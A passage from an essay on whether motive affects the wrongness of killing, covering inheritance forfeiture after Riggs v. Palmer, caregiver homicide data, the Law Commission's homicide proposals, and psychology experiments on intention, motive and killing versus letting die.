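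An heir who kills for an inheritance may lose it as well as go to prison. In 1882 Elmer Palmer, a 16-year-old in New York State, poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his property and was thinking of changing his will. The will was valid, and the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), the state's highest court still refused to let Elmer inherit. Judge Robert Earl relied on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. Judge John Clinton Gray argued in dissent that legislators had settled who inherits, and that taking the property would add to the punishment the criminal law had already imposed.

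Most American states now have statutes that stop killers from inheriting, and English judges developed a similar rule called forfeiture. These rules deter killing for gain, but they apply whether or not the killer wanted the money. Daniel would lose the $300,000 in Mercy as well as in Gain. Under the Forfeiture Act 1982, English courts can soften the rule after considering how the killer and the victim behaved, and they have done so for people who helped a dying husband or wife travel to Switzerland. They can't soften it for anyone convicted of murder, whatever the motive.

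The rule is also less effective against economic motives than it seems. In England and Wales, for deaths since 1 February 2012, the law treats the killer as if he had died before the victim, so his children can often inherit in his place. A father who kills his mother to give his children a better start may therefore achieve his aim. The rule also covers only what the killer gains, so it does not affect expenses he avoids. If Daniel paid for Ruth's care out of his own wages, her death would save him $5,000 a month, and he would keep those savings.

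### How often do relatives kill for gain?

It is hard to say how courts treat motive in these cases, because the available figures mostly measure other things. The Korea Times reports that South Korea's Police Science Institute studied 228 caregiver killings that ended in guilty verdicts between 2007 and 2023. A lack of family support was behind 75.8 percent of them. Courts gave 36 of these verdicts from 2007 to 2012 and 113 from 2018 to 2023, which leaves 79 for 2013 to 2017. The yearly average therefore rose from 6 to about 16 and then to about 19, so most of the increase happened before 2018.

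Japan has more cases. Yuhara (2016) found 716 care-related killings over 18 years, about 40 a year, and saw no sign that public long-term care insurance, introduced in 2000, had reduced them. Yuhara (2011) noted that since 2007 the Japanese police have published the number of crimes they attribute directly to exhaustion from caring or nursing. She also cited a survey of 8,486 home carers, in which about one in four was depressed and about three in ten of those aged 65 or over sometimes wanted to die.

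These studies show that killings by desperate carers happen regularly, but they can't show that killings by heirs are rare, because they include only killings connected with care. The official homicide figures for England and Wales have a category for killings in furtherance of theft or gain, but it doesn't separate killings by heirs from killings by burglars.

Any count of convictions probably also underestimates killing for gain. Carers like Katagiri often try to die beside the victim or confess at once, but an heir who poisons his 84-year-old mother wants her death to look natural, and a doctor who expects her to die may not look for poison. If the police catch him, he has good reason to say he acted from pity.

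### Should motive count towards guilt?

The American legal philosopher Douglas Husak has argued that criminal lawyers already rely on motive more than they admit. Whether a blow was self-defence can depend on why the person struck it, and entering a building becomes burglary if the intruder means to steal. Defenders of the usual doctrine can reply that these are further intentions, not motives, but as we saw, a killer's motive usually has the same content as the last in his series of intentions. Legislators could define a crime of "killing in order to inherit" as easily as they defined burglary, and the German code comes close to doing so.

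The British legal theorist Alan Norrie objects to separating intention from motive on more political grounds. He argues that judges and reformers did this partly to keep courts from considering poverty, since a hungry thief intends to steal just as a rich one does. In an English murder trial, Katagiri's unpaid rent would be irrelevant to guilt. At sentencing, the judge could shorten his minimum term because of it but would still have to impose a life sentence.

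The main argument against a lesser offence of mercy killing is that it would give weak and disabled people less protection than healthy people, a warning endorsed by Care Not Killing, an alliance that opposes assisted dying. The offence would depend on the killer's pity and not on the victim's age, but people rarely feel such pity for a healthy woman of 39. In practice, killing Ruth would often be a lesser crime than killing Anna, which should trouble anyone who accepts the equal wrongness thesis. A greedy son could also claim to have felt pity, and prosecutors might find this hard to disprove.

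The Law Commission is reviewing the whole law of homicide, and in June 2026 it proposed dividing murder in two. Killing with intent to kill would be first-degree murder, with a mandatory life sentence. Killing with intent to cause serious injury would be second-degree murder, with a maximum sentence of life. Anyone who intended to kill but had a partial defence would receive a new verdict of "murder with a partial defence", also with a maximum of life. The proposals grade murders by intention, not motive. In Mercy, Daniel would be guilty of first-degree murder, while a gangster who meant only to cripple his victim would be guilty of second-degree murder if the victim died.

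In the summary of its consultation paper *Homicide Offences*, the Law Commission accepts that real compassion or valid consent can reduce a killer's culpability, but provisionally concludes that neither deserves a separate offence. It reasons that such killers intend to kill, which is a core feature of murder, and that an exception would make the law less coherent. It also says it had received no evidence that existing defences, prosecutors' discretion and sentencing were inadequate.

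The first reason is weaker than it looks, because people with diminished responsibility may also intend to kill, and the Law Commission would still give them a separate verdict. The better argument is that compassion doesn't impair a person's ability to choose. In 2006 the Law Commission warned against making diminished responsibility a "backdoor route" to an excuse for caring but rational killers. It has now heard that defendants in mercy cases often rely on that defence, although it wasn't designed for them.

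This stretching may result more from the mandatory life sentence than from any theory of guilt. Japanese judges could convict the Ehime defendant of murder and still suspend the sentence, so they had little need to argue about whether hardship made it a different crime. English judges must impose a life sentence for murder, and the government and the Law Commission have agreed to keep that rule for the most serious murders. So if lawyers think a son who killed out of pity doesn't deserve a life sentence, they have to look for a defence.

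The Law Commission has left open whether to create a partial defence for mercy killing. *Law of homicide* (2026) schedules a paper on defences and sentencing, including a new Schedule 21, for summer 2027 and the final report for 2028. The Commission's consultation on offences, which closed on 30 September 2026, asked whether failing to get medical help for someone who then dies should be a separate crime. At present, failing to help is a crime only in limited circumstances, such as when a person has a duty of care. In Withheld Help, Daniel's guilt might therefore depend on whether he had taken on his mother's care, however much he wanted her money.

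## How do people outside philosophy weigh the act against the motive?

Many of the arguments about killing and motive depend on what readers find obvious. McMahan relied on his reaction to the soldiers who shot Young and Old, Rachels expected nobody to accept Jones's excuse, and Herman thought the emergency room doctor obviously acted wrongly. If most people react differently, or if their reactions depend on something irrelevant, these arguments are somewhat weaker. Psychologists have tested many such reactions, though more often with injuries and thefts than with killings for money.

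### Belief, desire and harm

In *Crime and punishment* (2008), the psychologist Fiery Cushman varied three things in short stories: whether a character believed she would cause harm, whether she wanted to, and whether the harm happened. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her sculpture class partner is holding. Depending on the version, she expects the heat to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, and she wants to burn it or only wants to join the metal. The metal then burns her partner, or the partner happens to let go and isn't hurt.

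Cushman recruited volunteers through a website and used answers from 1,120 of them in his first three experiments. Each volunteer read eight stories and answered the same question about each on a seven-point scale. The table shows the percentage of the variation in the answers that each factor explained in the first two experiments.

| Question | What she believed | What she wanted | Whether harm happened |
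|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62 | 21 | 3 |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63 | 21 | 3 |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50 | 13 | 22 |
| How much punishment? | 38 | 30 | 20 |

These figures don't fit a simple act-based view. The volunteers judged wrongness and permissibility almost entirely by what Jenny had in mind, and the burn mattered much more when they assigned blame or punishment. In Broad's terms, they seem to have been asking whether the act was formally right.

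Belief also mattered much more than desire. Cushman pointed out that it is wrong to serve a guest a cake you believe is poisoned, even if you don't want to hurt him, but it isn't wrong to serve a cake you hope is poisoned if you are sure it's safe.

Gain, Need and Mercy would count as the same case in this design, because Daniel's belief and intention don't change and Ruth dies each time. Cushman varied whether the people in his scenarios wanted to do harm, but not why. His results are good evidence that ordinary judgements of wrongness depend on belief and intention, but they don't show whether greed or pity makes a further difference.

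His third experiment gives a reason to distrust some judgements about blame. This time the harm always happened, but the character didn't always cause it. For example, Jenny's partner lets go in time, then picks up a different piece of hot metal and burns her hand. People blamed a character who tried and failed to do harm less when the harm happened anyway than when nobody got hurt.

If the same pattern holds for killing, people would blame Daniel less if he poisoned Ruth's tea and she choked to death before drinking it than if she spilt the tea and lived. This is hard to defend, because he does the same thing for the same reason in both cases. Cushman explains the pattern by two competing mental processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an act and examine the person's state of mind. When something else caused the harm, the first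 process leads them to clear the person, even though he meant to cause it.

In their review *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) keep Cushman's distinction between wrongness and punishment but qualify his explanation. Some later researchers think bad results affect blame partly because people infer that the person was careless. This would explain why people blame somebody for an accident, but it doesn't apply to Daniel, who measures the dose carefully.

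### When only the motive changes

Other experiments have kept the act the same and changed the reason for it. In one that Kupfer and colleagues describe, Mark Alicke told people about a driver who caused an accident because he was speeding home to hide something. People attributed worse states of mind to him, such as recklessness or selfishness, if he wanted to hide cocaine rather than an anniversary present.

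Eric Uhlmann and other psychologists found that people can approve of an act and disapprove of the person who does it. They described someone who throws a dying man out of a lifeboat to stop it sinking with everyone in it. Participants tended to think this was the right thing to do, but they didn't think well of the character of a person who would do it. They thought worse of that person if he also saved his own life, because they suspected him of acting out of self-interest. These reactions fit Mill's view of motives. The case also resembles that of the family on the ice who leave the grandmother behind, since they too save themselves.

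People even condemn motives that have no effect on what happens. They think badly of a fund manager who hopes for a natural disaster because he would profit from it, although he can't cause one. They would probably judge Daniel's delight in Refused Treatment the same way.

People can also think badly of someone who does a good deed from a selfish motive. They think worse of a man who volunteers at a homeless shelter to win the affection of a woman who works there than of a man who works at a coffee shop for the same reason. The homeless are better off for his help, so it is hard to believe that choosing the shelter was more wrong. Most people would presumably think badly of Rachels's Jill, too.

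The closest evidence on killings comes from a British survey in the 1990s by the criminal justice researcher Barry Mitchell, *Public perceptions of homicide and criminal justice*. His sample was representative of England and Wales, and 822 people took part, 71 percent of those selected. They ranked eight imaginary homicides by seriousness, suggested sentences for the most and least serious, and reconsidered one case after the interviewer changed a single detail.

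According to Times Higher Education, they thought mercy killings less serious than killings in self-defence. They also judged a burglar who killed a woman in a panic more harshly than someone who killed a violent spouse. English law treats mercy and self-defence in nearly the opposite way, since reasonable self-defence is a complete defence to murder and mercy is no defence.

A mercy killing normally differs from a killing during a burglary in the victim's situation as well as the killer's motive. The victim of a mercy killing is suffering, may have little time left, and may have asked to die, which can make the killing less wrong on an act-based view, whatever the killer felt. So if people judge the two killings differently, that doesn't show that the public cares about motive more than the law does. A better test would describe the same victim and the same dose twice and change only the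 reason, as in Gain and Mercy.

Such a test would still tell participants the motive, which neighbours and jurors in real cases have to guess. People tend to overestimate how often others act out of self-interest. For example, they underestimate how many paid blood donors would have given blood for nothing. A son who looked after his mother devotedly and then inherited her house may therefore seem greedier than he was.

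### Ten societies

Most of this research took place in rich Western countries. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, presented the same stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, including hunter-gatherers, herders and people who grow their own food. The others were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

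The stories were about a man who hits someone, poisons a village well, steals a bag or breaks a food taboo. In some versions he does it on purpose, and in others by accident. Other versions leave out his intention but give him a reason to do it or not to do it. The thief, for example, has seen that the bag contains either expensive things or nothing valuable. People rated how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment or reward, and what others would think of him.

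Across all ten societies, acting on purpose or with an incentive multiplied the odds of a judgement one point harsher by about five overall, by about seven for poisoning the well and by twenty for theft. But the effect varied greatly between societies. It was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and overall it was not statistically significant among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

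An incentive had about the same effect as a stated intention. This may be simply because motive is evidence of intention, since a man who has seen the valuables probably took the bag on purpose. English prosecutors use motive in the same way. The result need not mean that people everywhere care about motive itself, and the stories did not compare a man who steals from greed with one who steals from hunger.

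Barrett and colleagues also used a second set of stories, closer to Need and Mercy, in which a man hits somebody. In every society, people were much more lenient if he was defending himself, or if he had to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. They were not more lenient in any society if he sincerely believed that hitting a weak person to toughen him up was admirable. Necessity seems to excuse people almost everywhere, but believing that one is doing good may not. We can't safely infer from this how the same people would judge Daniel's pity, since some of them might think pity was a good reason.

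The anthropologist Dan Sperber criticised the study in a blog post, *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (2016). He doubted that words such as "bad" and "punishment" meant the same thing in all ten societies. The Yasawans had given nearly the same mild answer to every story in the first set, so he suggested they might have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale. Barrett replied that some or all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories, and that explaining it would take many more years of work.

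Sperber's suggestion can't be the whole explanation, because the Yasawans did distinguish self-defence and necessity from ordinary violence in the second set. But his general doubt is reasonable. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe a similar puzzle in Madagascar, where people believe that incest brings catastrophe even when the couple did not know they were related. The same people understand intention well when they discuss other wrongs, and even when they discuss who is to blame for incest, but they also worry about what incest would do to their society. People who seem to ignore a killer's reasons may likewise be answering a different question.

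### Killing and letting die

Cushman and Young (2011) report that ordinary people, like many philosophers, judge killing to be worse than letting die, and harm used as a means to be worse than harm caused as a side effect. They found that the difference between acting and not acting influences moral judgement mainly through causation, because people think that someone who acts has caused the death to a greater degree than someone who stands by. The difference between means and side effects influences moral judgement mainly through intention.

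But moral judgements can also affect what people say about causes and intentions. *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008) describes an experiment about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. The rules let administrative staff, but not professors, take them. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. People tended to say that the professor had caused the problem and the assistant hadn't, although each had taken one pen.

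In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe found a similar effect on judgments of intention. He described a company chairman who starts a profitable programme and says he doesn't care what it does to the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 percent of people said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23 percent said he had helped intentionally. Kupfer and colleagues also cite evidence that people think selfish individuals act more intentionally than unselfish ones who do the same thing. So if Daniel gives Ruth a proper dose of painkiller while looking forward to the money, observers' dislike of him may lead them to conclude that he intends her death, even if his plan is only to ease her pain.

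In 2008, Cushman, Knobe and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong tested how people distinguish doing from allowing. They described a doctor who disconnects an unconscious homeless man from a respirator. The man would never have woken up and had at most two weeks to live. In one version, the doctor thinks the man deserves to die with dignity. In the other, he calls the man a bum who is using up his time and resources. People were more inclined to say that the contemptuous doctor had ended the man's life and that the kind one had allowed it to end.

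Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing Mercy with a killing to save money, although the second doctor shows contempt as well as a wish to save resources. It supports Rickless's suspicion that malice affects what we call a killing.

The result is a problem for arguments from paired cases. A philosopher may present two cases as alike except that one is a killing, and then ask whether the killing seems worse. If readers decide that it is a killing partly because it seems worse, their answer can't show that killing is worse in itself. This is most likely to happen in borderline cases, such as taking away a net or switching off a machine. When people's verdict on the jumper's death depends on who owns the net, they may only be expressing a view about property.

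The Smith and Jones example is less vulnerable to this objection, because nobody needs a moral opinion to see that Smith drowned his cousin and Jones watched his drown. But Jones's wickedness may lead readers to hold him more responsible for causing the death than they would a frightened bystander. This would make Smith and Jones seem more alike, and Rachels's conclusion depends on how alike they seem. The experiments show that moral opinions influence whether people classify a case as killing or letting die, but not that the difference between the two is only a moral opinion.

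### Why a common judgement may be wrong

A survey can disprove a philosopher's claim that everybody agrees, but it can't show that the majority is right. Even if a careful survey in southern Tamil Nadu found that most neighbours see the killing of old relatives as mercy, the man who escaped in 2010 would still have had a good reason to run.

People's answers also vary with things that don't affect how wrong an act is. Kupfer and colleagues report that people judge the same misdeed less wrong when their own relative or friend commits it than when a stranger does. Killing Ruth would be no less wrong if the respondent were Daniel's cousin.

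Rating scales also often mix wrongness with blame. Mitchell asked how "serious" each homicide was, which could mean either. Barrett and colleagues asked separately about the act, the punishment and the man's reputation, but combined the answers because they were so similar. Suppose a woman thinks Gain and Mercy are equally wrong but Daniel deserves more blame in Gain. If a researcher asks her only how bad each killing was, she may give Gain a 7 and Mercy a 5 because she has no other way to express her disgust at his greed. Someone who thinks greed makes the killing more wrong could give the same ratings.

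Researchers could separate these views by asking the same people how much they blame the son and how many lives the killing would have to save before Daniel was allowed to do it. If people gave the same number for the greedy son and the pitying son, but blamed the greedy son more, they would be agreeing with Mill. If they gave a higher number for the greedy son, Slote could say that they had noticed something real about the act, and Mill could say that their dislike of greed had biased them. We would have to return to the moral arguments to choose between these replies.
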